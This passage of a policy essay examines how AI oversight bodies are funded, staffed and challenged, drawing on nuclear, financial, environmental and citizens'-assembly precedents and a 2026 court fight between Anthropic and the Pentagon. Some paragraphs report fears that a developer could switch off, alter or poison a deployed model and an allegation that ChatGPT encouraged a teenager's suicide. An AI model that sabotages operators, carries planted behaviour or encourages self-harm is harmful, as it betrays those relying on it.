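Central payment is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, with no right to withhold it after a bad assessment. Under the Hassabis proposal, companies would pay a shared body, which is safer than each company paying its own evaluator.

Randomly assigning assessors is harder here because few teams can test a frontier model, and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work of this kind. A body might choose each developer's team by lot from five qualified ones and keep it in place for three years, so that the developer could not replace a strict team with a lenient one.

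Repeat checks are in one way easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model. Factory pollution had changed by the time the engineers arrived, typically ten days after the audit. But there are few AI models to test, so an evaluator who files false reports is less likely to face a check. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An evaluator who tests two models a year and files false reports on both has a 36% chance. To raise that to 89%, the body would have to repeat about two thirds of the evaluations.

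A second team of AI evaluators can also show only that the first was careless or dishonest. The engineers' reading in Gujarat was close to the truth, but two honest teams of evaluators using the same weak test will agree and may both be wrong. Accuracy bonuses are therefore a poor idea for now, because they would mainly reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever checks them.

### The nuclear operators' institute

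The strongest case for letting an industry pay for its own oversight is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded and funded after Three Mile Island. INPO does not lobby. Roughly every two years, its inspectors, who include engineers on loan from other utilities, spend about two weeks at each plant and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer charges more for plants with poor grades.

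The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why this works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Another serious accident anywhere might have closed every plant in the country, so each company had a reason to care about the worst operator. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about its management, but the warnings had little effect until the government stepped in. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's directors that management's recovery plan was inadequate, and the chief executive and the president soon left.

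Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and deregulation of electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep plants running. INPO did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse in time either.

AI companies share some of the utilities' fear, since a disaster at one laboratory could bring harsh laws for all of them. But most utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could teach each other how to run a plant without losing business. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from one would learn the other's most valuable secrets. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but leaves the public relying on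 the NRC. An AI version of INPO would need a regulator as strong as the NRC, and the United States doesn't currently have one for AI.

### FINRA's record with brokers

The evidence on FINRA is more mixed. In its favour, industry fees pay for a lot of inspection. A 2011 study by SEC staff reported that in the previous year the SEC, which Congress funds, had examined about 9% of the investment advisers it oversees. FINRA was examining around half of its brokerage firms each year. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which made possible the research most critical of the industry.

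Using those records, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) studied brokers who had persuaded arbitrators in FINRA's own dispute system to erase complaints from their records. These brokers were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the system was deleting useful warnings. FINRA later tightened the rules for erasing complaints.

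Neither study shows that industry funding caused the leniency, because there is no publicly funded regulator of the same brokers to compare with FINRA. The studies and the inspection figures together suggest that an industry levy can pay for plenty of examiners, and that outsiders should watch most closely how the body treats the offenders it finds.

### Assessors whom politicians can dismiss

When assessors are publicly funded, they have no paying client, but a politician still appoints them. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from the American limit on fine particles, a form of air pollution that damages the heart and lungs. In 2018 the EPA's leaders disbanded a panel of specialists who were helping its clean-air committee to review the limit. Most members of the remaining committee, whom the same leaders had appointed, then advised keeping the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic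 metre, and the EPA kept it. The disbanded specialists met anyway, reviewed the same evidence and recommended a stricter limit. In 2021 a new administration dismissed the whole committee. The new committee also found 12 too high, and in 2024 the EPA lowered the limit to 9.

Some new research had appeared by then, but the specialists had already reached their conclusion in 2019, so changing the members was probably enough to change the advice. Both administrations replaced advisers and got advice that suited their policy. The second committee may well have been right about the science, but the replacements would make it easier for a third administration to dismiss the committee's advice as political.

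In June 2025 US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccination, saying that it had too many conflicts of interest. In December their replacements voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, which had been American policy since 1991. Kennedy's stated reason is legitimate in principle, because a government must be able to remove experts who have been captured by outside interests. But it could remove individual members for conflicts that an independent body has confirmed, without letting a minister choose a whole new committee at once.

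The effect of dismissing an agency's head is harder to trace. President Trump removed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, in June 2025, four years before his term ended. Any effect on the remaining commissioners is hard to separate from the effect of the order to license reactors faster. Central banks provide better data because there are many of them. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that laws protecting a central bank's independence were associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, frequent replacement of the governor was associated with higher inflation. High inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal, so the link doesn't prove that replacing governors raises inflation. It does suggest that a fixed term helps only where politicians respect it. For most American agency heads, a fixed term is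 now largely a convention.

### Which safeguards have support

The table ranks the main safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they improve assessments.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main limit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks together | Strong: a randomised experiment | Few evaluators and models; no agreed measure of the truth |
| Pooled fees alone | Moderate: many studies show bias when the client pays directly, but few test the remedy | Companies may still influence whoever runs the pool |
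| Separating safety from promotion | Moderate: the AEC's record before the split, with mixed results after it | The regulator may become too cautious |
| Peer inspection funded by the industry | Moderate: INPO, without a comparison group | Rivals will not share secrets; needs a strong regulator |
| Fixed terms | Suggestive: central banks | Weak where a president can dismiss anyone |
| Public reasons | Plausible: little direct evidence | Some findings must stay secret |
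| Accreditation and rotation alone | Poor: Gujarat had both, and auditors still lied | Developers can shop for a lenient evaluator |

The last row matters most for current law. California's SB 813 relies mainly on accrediting verifiers, whom developers choose and pay. Paying verifiers from a common fund and assigning them by lottery would be a modest change, and Gujarat did something similar with far less money than the AI industry has.

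Any design should include public reasons for decisions, despite the thin evidence, because publishing them takes little effort and makes other failures visible. If the AEC had published its cooling tests, or the FAA had published its managers' reasons for overruling their engineers, outsiders could have objected in time. It is less certain that an objection would have changed anything, since the EPA explained its decisions on fine particles at length both times.

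## Does participation change decisions?

When an agency publishes its reasons, outsiders have something to object to, but that does them little good if the decision can't change. Judging a participation process requires knowing what the participants recommended, what the decider adopted, and whether the result was better or more widely accepted. Supporters of public participation often cite how many people took part or how many of their proposals a government accepted, but neither number is enough. A government may adopt a proposal it had already planned, and people may be happier with a decision that their participation did not change.

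Two studies of village government separate these effects unusually well. Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local development projects. Villages picked at random held a direct vote, and the others left the choice to meetings of representatives. The votes had little effect on which projects won, but they made villagers much more satisfied with the outcome. In India, the law reserves a third of village council leaderships for women and rotates the reserved posts at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared 265 councils in 2004 and found that women leaders invested more in drinking water, which women in those villages had asked for more often than men. These women ran their councils, so the study is better evidence for the effect of holding power than for the effect of an advisory seat.

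### Ireland's assembly and the abortion referendum

In 2016 the Irish parliament set up a citizens' assembly made up of a chair and 99 people chosen by lot. Its hardest subject was the Eighth Amendment, which gave a foetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life and so banned nearly all abortions. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee considered the recommendations and reported in December, and the government called a referendum. On 25 May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the amendment, according to Carnegie UK.

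The assembly made a recommendation, the government largely adopted it, and the public accepted the result. How much the assembly contributed is harder to say. Involve's *Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* (2018) cites a poll from May 2017 in which only 23% of the public wanted to go about as far as the assembly. But someone could vote for repeal and still want a stricter law, so the poll doesn't show that the assembly won over the other voters. The Gazette reported that, according to academics, many voters had made up their minds before the campaign began. The assembly's clearest effect was probably on politicians, who learned that ordinary people would support a broad reform after hearing the arguments.

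The assembly's other work, and that of the constitutional convention before it, had mixed results. The convention sat from 2012 to 2014 and had 66 citizens and 33 politicians. Its research director, David Farrell, listed what became of its proposals in Irish Politics Forum's *What happens after a citizens' assembly* (2018). The convention made 38 recommendations on ten topics, and by July 2018 there had been some progress on eight of them. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 by 62% to 38%, but rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates the same day. The government never formally answered the proposals on parliamentary reform, but parliament carried out most of them. The government also promised a referendum on the voting age for 2015, but had not held it three years later.

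A reader replied to Farrell that the assemblies might have been political cover for referendums that junior coalition parties already wanted. This is plausible for same-sex marriage, which the Labour Party had supported before entering government. It explains less about abortion, where the assembly proposed a broader reform than many politicians had been discussing.

An assembly's support also doesn't guarantee that the public will agree. In March 2024, about 74% of Irish voters rejected replacing the constitution's words about women's duties in the home with a new clause on care. The convention and a later assembly had both recommended changing those words. But the government's wording was weaker than the later assembly wanted, so the vote didn't test that assembly's proposal.

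### Three counts of the French climate convention

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The convention met for nine months, cost about €6.7 million and produced 149 proposals. Macron had promised to send them "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. In June 2020 he used three vetoes, which he called jokers, and accepted the other 146.

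Counts differ on how many of the French climate convention's proposals the government adopted. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, counted them after parliament passed the main law in 2021. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) reexamined the question several years later.

| | As proposed | Modified or in part | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
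| Macron's promise, June 2020 | 146 | – | 3 |
| Carbone 4 | 18 (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The lowest figure comes from *What to learn from three French Citizens’ Assemblies*, in which two democracy activists, Bourdeaud and Ollivier, found that the government had effectively implemented only 15 proposals. Still, all three counts show that the government adopted between 10% and 20% of the proposals as written, and the two in the table show that it adopted most of the rest in a weaker or altered form. The counts don't establish how much credit an altered proposal deserves. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, and in practice the ban covered three routes.

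Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and was more responsive to detailed proposals. They also found that some of the convention's recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before it met. This suggests that the citizens helped set the agenda, which a count of adopted proposals would not show.

At their last meeting, the convention's members gave the government 3.7 out of 10 overall and 2.5 on whether its response would achieve the 40% cut, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens’ panel slams French government response*. Nobody can yet say how much the convention has reduced French emissions, because the government might have passed some of the same measures anyway.

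### Why a prior commitment seems to matter

The Irish government had less room to dilute a proposal than the French government. Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution, so once the assembly had recommended a change, the government had to either call a vote or visibly decline to. Macron promised more, but nobody was responsible for checking the bill against the proposals, and ministers could rewrite each proposal before parliament saw it. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep. Giraudet and colleagues (2022), who observed the convention, want stronger rules, fixed in advance, on how a government follows up.

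If the government has made no commitment to an assembly, the assembly's report has to compete with ministers' other priorities. Britain held a climate assembly at the same time as France, but parliamentary committees had convened it and the government had no obligation to act on its recommendations. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British climate research centre, concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence so far, perhaps because policymakers have no easy way to incorporate their recommendations.

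This evidence doesn't prove that commitments work, because governments may commit themselves mainly when they expect to like the answer. The commitment would then reflect their willingness rather than cause it. Still, a promise to hold a vote by a certain date is easier to keep than a promise to accept whatever citizens propose, and everyone can see if the government misses the date. Landemore's proposed global assembly on AI would begin with neither promise.

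### Who shaped the EU's code of practice

The largest test of participation in AI rules so far is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but following it makes it simpler for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote it in several drafts between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

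Participants did not have equal access. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) reports that civil society made up 11% of participants and industry nearly half. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that in the large meetings the other participants had to submit questions in advance through an app and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant said that organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber model developers, since most companies don't build such models.

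The drafts show influence from both sides. The second draft required developers to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". In lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make this assessment optional. The third draft made it optional, along with the assessment of other risks to fundamental rights. The timing suggests that the lobbying worked but doesn't prove it, since the drafters' stated reason was that other laws dealt with these risks better. The third draft also required developers to publish their safety documents only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risk. But it extended how long they had to keep records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36, because participants had called 12 too short.

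Civil society groups protested against the code's treatment of fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft discouraged developers from assessing risks to these rights, because it told them to select only risks "specific to the high impact capabilities" of their models. In the final version, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must consider risks to fundamental rights as one of five types when they list the dangers of a model. This was a partial win, because only four risks are always on the list (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and the condition that the Center objected to is still there.

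It is hard to say who won that concession, since members of the European Parliament had also protested. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, claimed some credit for parliament but said developers had obtained important concessions too. He and several colleagues complained that the Commission had allowed late cuts to the final draft without consulting parliament, while most developers had reportedly seen the full text. A technology lobby group, also quoted in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still found the code too prescriptive. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, a human rights group that took part, calls the final version more balanced than the drafts but says it put companies' interests first.

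Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) point out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some officials treated the signatures of big technology firms as the measure of success, so the firms could bargain by threatening not to sign. Better meetings would not have removed this advantage. Reporters Without Borders had no such leverage, and when it walked out of the process, the code could go ahead without it. Shortly before the final version appeared, Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to resist the firms' pressure, because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code. Twenty-six companies were among the first signatories, according to Euronews, and Meta refused to sign.

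According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, consultants with business ties to model developers reviewed or summarised the hundreds of written submissions for the drafters. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025. There is no evidence that the consultants slanted anything, but European Partnership for Democracy says it is unclear how the drafters used civil society's comments. The EU's Advisory Forum gives civil society groups a more permanent place but is too new to have a record.

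No one knows whether the code makes models safer. The Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until August 2026, and no one has compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, the list of principles that developers use to train it. The sample roughly matched the adult population by age, sex, income and region. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. The researchers kept the statements that had support in both main opinion groups and dropped those that divided the groups, such as statements on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

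About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

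This is rare evidence on the third measure, because the researchers could compare the public's version with the company's. But the public's model was only an experiment. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the model's constitution. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot answers. It changed some of the passages in its rules that people disagreed with and declined to change others.

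In both cases the company chose the question, the participants and which results to use. Both exercises were about how a model should talk to people. Neither company asked participants whether it should release the model or what risk to outsiders would be acceptable.

### Seats at ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has given outsiders formal seats for much longer than any AI body. It is a Californian nonprofit that has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998. Its board has 16 voting members. A nominating committee picks eight, three bodies that make policy on names and addresses pick two each, a committee for ordinary internet users picks one, and the chief executive has the last seat. Governments have no vote, but the board needs a 60% majority to reject advice they all agree on.

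Since 2016 five groups, including the users' committee and the governments' committee, have together held powers over the board. They can reject its budget or remove all the directors except the chief executive, but for either step four of the five must be in favour and no more than one against. They don't appear to have ever done either. The threat may still make the board more careful, though there is no good way to measure that. (A separate independent review hears complaints that ICANN has broken its own bylaws.)

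Protest from outside has sometimes mattered more. In 2019 the nonprofit that controlled the .org registry agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for over $1 billion. Charities that used .org addresses feared higher prices and campaigned against the sale, and ICANN refused its consent in April 2020. But two weeks earlier California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits there, had also urged ICANN to refuse, so the refusal can't be credited to the charities alone.

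In 2000 ICANN also let users vote directly, in a worldwide online election for five directors. About 158,000 people registered, but only about 34,000 voted, and ICANN soon abandoned such elections. Later evaluations found that the seats mostly serve people who have time to take part. A 2015 review of the body that makes policy for names such as .com found that a small group, largely from North America and Europe, did much of the work. In 2017 reviewers of the users' committee found that few ordinary users took part and that the same people kept moving between its leading posts. The committee disputed much of that report.

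Participants seem to accept these inequalities. The political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte interviewed 467 people involved in ICANN. Many saw large differences in influence between regions, language groups and sexes, but this did little to reduce their confidence in the organisation. The study is a weak test of legitimacy because its sample did not include people who had given up on ICANN or never heard of it.

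### People harmed by AI systems

No public record shows that people harmed by AI have used a consultation, a seat on a governing body or an assembly to change a decision to release a frontier model. They may have changed safeguards through lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. About a week later the company announced that parental controls would arrive within a month. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced the announcement, but OpenAI may already have been planning the controls. Few injured people can bring such a case, and a lawsuit comes after the harm.

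A study could test whether a formal process works better. Suppose a panel of patients and hospital staff makes 40 recommendations on how a developer should release models that are good at hacking, such as warning hospitals two weeks ahead. Researchers give the developer 20 of them, chosen at random, before it decides, and hold back the other 20 until afterwards. Anything urgent goes to the developer at once and is left out of the study. If the developer adopts eight of the 20 it saw and six of the 20 it didn't, the panel's real effect is about ten percentage points. Counting only the eight adoptions would suggest a 40% success rate, even though most of that success would have happened anyway.

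Reliably telling 40% from 30% would take about 350 recommendations in each group, so several developers would have to take part over several years. A larger difference, such as 40% against 10%, would take about 32 in each group. Both figures assume that the recommendations are independent. Related recommendations would have to go in the same group, because a developer that reads about warning hospitals may also think of warning power companies. Keeping them together would raise the numbers needed.

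The study would also have to track what happened after the decision. Researchers could compare how quickly hospitals fixed their software with and without the warnings, and ask patients who had not been on the panel whether they thought the decision was fair.

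## Do appeals and reviews correct mistakes?

Appeals correct mistakes, but only those that somebody has the right, money and time to contest. The challenger may be someone who had no influence on the decision, but in AI governance it is usually a developer objecting to a restriction. A patient harmed by a model that a regulator should have stopped has far fewer options.

### Choices in designing an appeal

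Suppose a regulator allows the release of a model that is good at hacking. A hospital fears that attackers will use it, a digital-rights group thinks the regulator ignored its own tests, and a rival developer wants to slow a competitor down. If only the company that received the decision may appeal, nobody will, because the developer got what it wanted. But opening appeals to everyone would let the rival use them to obstruct its competitor. A reasonable compromise is to allow appeals from people with a concrete injury at stake and organisations that meet published conditions, and to let the reviewer dismiss weak cases within days.

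The designer also has to choose between merits review and procedural review. A merits reviewer could examine the tests and refuse the release. A procedural reviewer who found a fault would normally send the decision back to the regulator, who could then reach the same result with better reasons. Merits review can correct more mistakes, but it needs technical staff as good as the regulator's. It can also give the policy decision to people who answer to nobody. One way to avoid this is to let the reviewer correct *p*, the estimated probability that the model is dangerous, and let the regulator weigh the harm of a dangerous release against that of a needless delay.

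Another choice is whether a decision stays in force during an appeal. This can matter more than the final ruling, because a frontier model may be out of date by the time a court rules. A short deadline for filing appeals gives the developer certainty, but it may shut out a hospital that discovers a danger months after the model's release.

Some evidence will be secret. Britain has used "special advocates" in immigration and terrorism cases since the late 1990s. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret material and argue for the person affected, but normally can't discuss the case with that person afterwards. An AI tribunal would probably need a cleared technical expert as well, since a lawyer is unlikely to notice a badly designed test.

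Finally, a ruling can bind the original decision-maker or only advise it. The tribunals proposed in some draft AI treaties would have the most difficulty enforcing binding rulings, because no police force can make the United States or China comply.

### One blacklisting, two courts

The fullest test of American court review in AI so far began in March 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It could challenge one designation in an ordinary federal trial court, but only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review the other, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*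 (2026). CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The second law lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice of its exclusion (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026).

Within 17 days, on 26 March, the California court blocked the designation before it, President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. The D.C. Circuit's first order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), issued on 8 April, left the other designation in force. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover, but they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the military's AI supply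 during a war. They did not yet consider who was right, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California issued her full ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing and had no adequate basis for calling it a supply-chain risk. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo that officials wrote after announcing two of the three measures.

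That memo made a technical mistake when it warned that Anthropic could switch off Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests and approves each replacement. The government then stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin concluded that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had told it about their concerns first. It took a lawsuit to correct the error, though a hearing before the decision would have delayed the government by only a few days.

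On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that a company can meet the definition without any bad motive. On the technical point, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. The judges also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless. Anthropic had been able to respond later in March, and Hegseth had rejected its arguments in June.

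That reasoning assumes an official is as open to persuasion after announcing a decision as before it, which seems optimistic. Hegseth had already attacked Anthropic in public, and reversing himself would have been embarrassing.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract. CCIA warns that under the majority's reading, a supplier that insists on ordinary licence terms can count as a security risk. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority worried that constrained AI models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

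The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider bans remain blocked. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November.

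Neither court replaced the Pentagon's judgement with its own. Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so even a complete victory would not have given Anthropic a contract. In a separate case in August, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had wrongly denied a hearing to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a military company. The court sent the listing back to the Pentagon for a proper procedure but did not cancel it.

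Outsiders could file briefs in these cases but had no right to bring the cases themselves. The D.C. Circuit opinion lists one outside brief supporting the government and 15 supporting Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, an American worried about AI surveillance could not have used this law to challenge the contract.

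### Remedies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives developers several chances to contest a decision. Before the European Commission fines the developer of a general-purpose model, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. Once fined, the company has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. Article 101 gives the EU's judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can conduct a merits review and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But if the Commission orders a company to withdraw a model, the court reviews only whether the order is lawful, and EU judges usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions.

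A developer can also argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. If the Commission puts it there anyway, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons.

Other people have less to work with, as the table shows.

| Who objects | Route | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | EU courts | Annulment of a decision; a changed fine |
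| Company that builds products on the model | Reasoned complaint to the AI Office | Possibly an investigation |
| Any person or organisation | Complaint to a national authority | The authority must take it into account |
| Person affected by certain high-risk uses of AI | Request to the organisation using the system | An explanation of the AI's role in the decision |
| Person injured by defective software | National court | Compensation |

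The third route is weak, at least for frontier models. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority that receives a patient's complaint can do little more than ask the Commission to act. If the Commission does nothing, the patient can't normally sue, because EU law generally allows people to sue over a failure to act only if they were entitled to receive the decision.

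The last route is a separate product liability law, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. It will help people who can prove an injury, but someone whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack may struggle to show which model the attacker used. Another planned EU law would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

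EU environmental law offers a better precedent for civil society. Qualified environmental groups can ask the Commission to review many of its decisions, and can go to court if it refuses. Opponents of glyphosate used this procedure to challenge the 2023 renewal of its EU approval. An equivalent rule for AI would let a patients' association challenge the Commission's failure to consider hospital security, without letting every unhappy user bring a case.

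### A duty to tell people and a right to object

A right to appeal is of little use to people who don't know there is anything to appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues examined rules for the AI systems that American governments use, for example to decide on welfare benefits. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to notify people, let them opt out, and offer human review and an appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept the appeal and human oversight but dropped the notice and the opt-out.

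North Carolina's rules tell state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but also state that they create no enforceable right. A resident who isn't notified can complain but can't force the agency to comply. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish this kind of duty, which an official owes to a superior, from a right that the affected person can use. They suggest asking, for any AI rule, where a person can complain and who has authority to correct the harm. Someone harmed by a frontier model often has no good answer to either question.

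### Why reversal rates mislead

An appeal system can reverse a large share of the decisions it reviews and still leave most mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a regulator makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. People appeal 45 of the 900 right decisions (5%) and 40 of the 100 wrong ones (40%). A perfect reviewer hears all 85 appeals and reverses the 40 wrong decisions, a reversal rate of 47%. The other 60 wrong decisions stand because nobody appealed them.

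If a regulator makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong, its error rate is 10%. If people appeal 85 of those decisions, and the 40 wrong ones among them are reversed, the reversal rate is 47%. A newspaper might report that the regulator gets nearly half its decisions wrong. Supporters of the appeal system might call the 40 corrections a success, but the other 60 wrong decisions remain because nobody appealed them.

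We can also learn almost nothing about the reviewer's quality from the reversal rate. If the reviewer got each case wrong 10% of the time, it would reverse 36 of the 40 wrong decisions and four or five of the 45 right ones. The reversal rate would be about 48%, almost the same as before, but 68 or 69 of the 1,000 decisions would end up wrong instead of 60.

Who can appeal also affects which errors get corrected. Suppose 50 of the 100 wrong decisions are needless restrictions and 50 are dangerous releases, and only developers can appeal. If they contest 40% of the needless restrictions and the reviewer corrects all 20, 80 errors remain, including all 50 dangerous releases. The reviewer overturns the regulator only for being too strict, so officials who dislike being overturned will learn to approve more models, even though the original errors were evenly split.

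### Older review bodies

Five older systems show how these choices work in practice.

| Body | Who can start a case | Effect of a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Users who disagree with Meta about a post; Meta itself | Binds Meta on that post; wider recommendations are advice |
| EU platform dispute bodies | Users of online platforms in the EU | Advises the platform |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a Bank project may harm | Goes to the Bank's board, which decides what to do |
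| ICANN's independent review | People or organisations harmed by a breach of ICANN's bylaws | Binds ICANN under its 2016 rules |
| WTO Appellate Body | Governments in a trade dispute | Bound them unless all WTO members rejected it |

Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta pays for through a trust, has reviewed decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020. In 2023 users submitted about 399,000 appeals and the Board issued just over 50 decisions, or roughly one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision about 90% of the time. Appeals rose to more than half a million in 2024.

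The 90% figure covers only cases that the Board chose because they were difficult or important, so it is not Meta's overall error rate. It also includes cases in which Meta admitted its mistake after the Board began considering them. In 2022 Meta reversed its decisions on 32 of the 50 posts that the Board had shortlisted. Meta's own reviewers evidently could have caught many of these errors earlier.

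The Board's advice on Meta's rules probably matters more than its rulings on individual posts, because a better rule also helps people who never appeal. By 2025 it had made more than 300 recommendations, and by the Board's own count Meta had carried out, or was carrying out, about three quarters of them in some form. For example, Meta now tells users more specifically which rule they have broken. As with the French climate convention, this count doesn't show which changes Meta would have made anyway. Meta can also still make its largest decisions without review. In January 2025 it loosened its hate-speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme without first asking the Board, which later criticised the changes as hasty.

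**The EU's platform dispute bodies** are open to many more people. Since 2024, the Digital Services Act has let users take a dispute with a large platform to a certified private body, usually free or for a small fee. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Like the 47% in the example, this figure doesn't measure how often platforms make mistakes.

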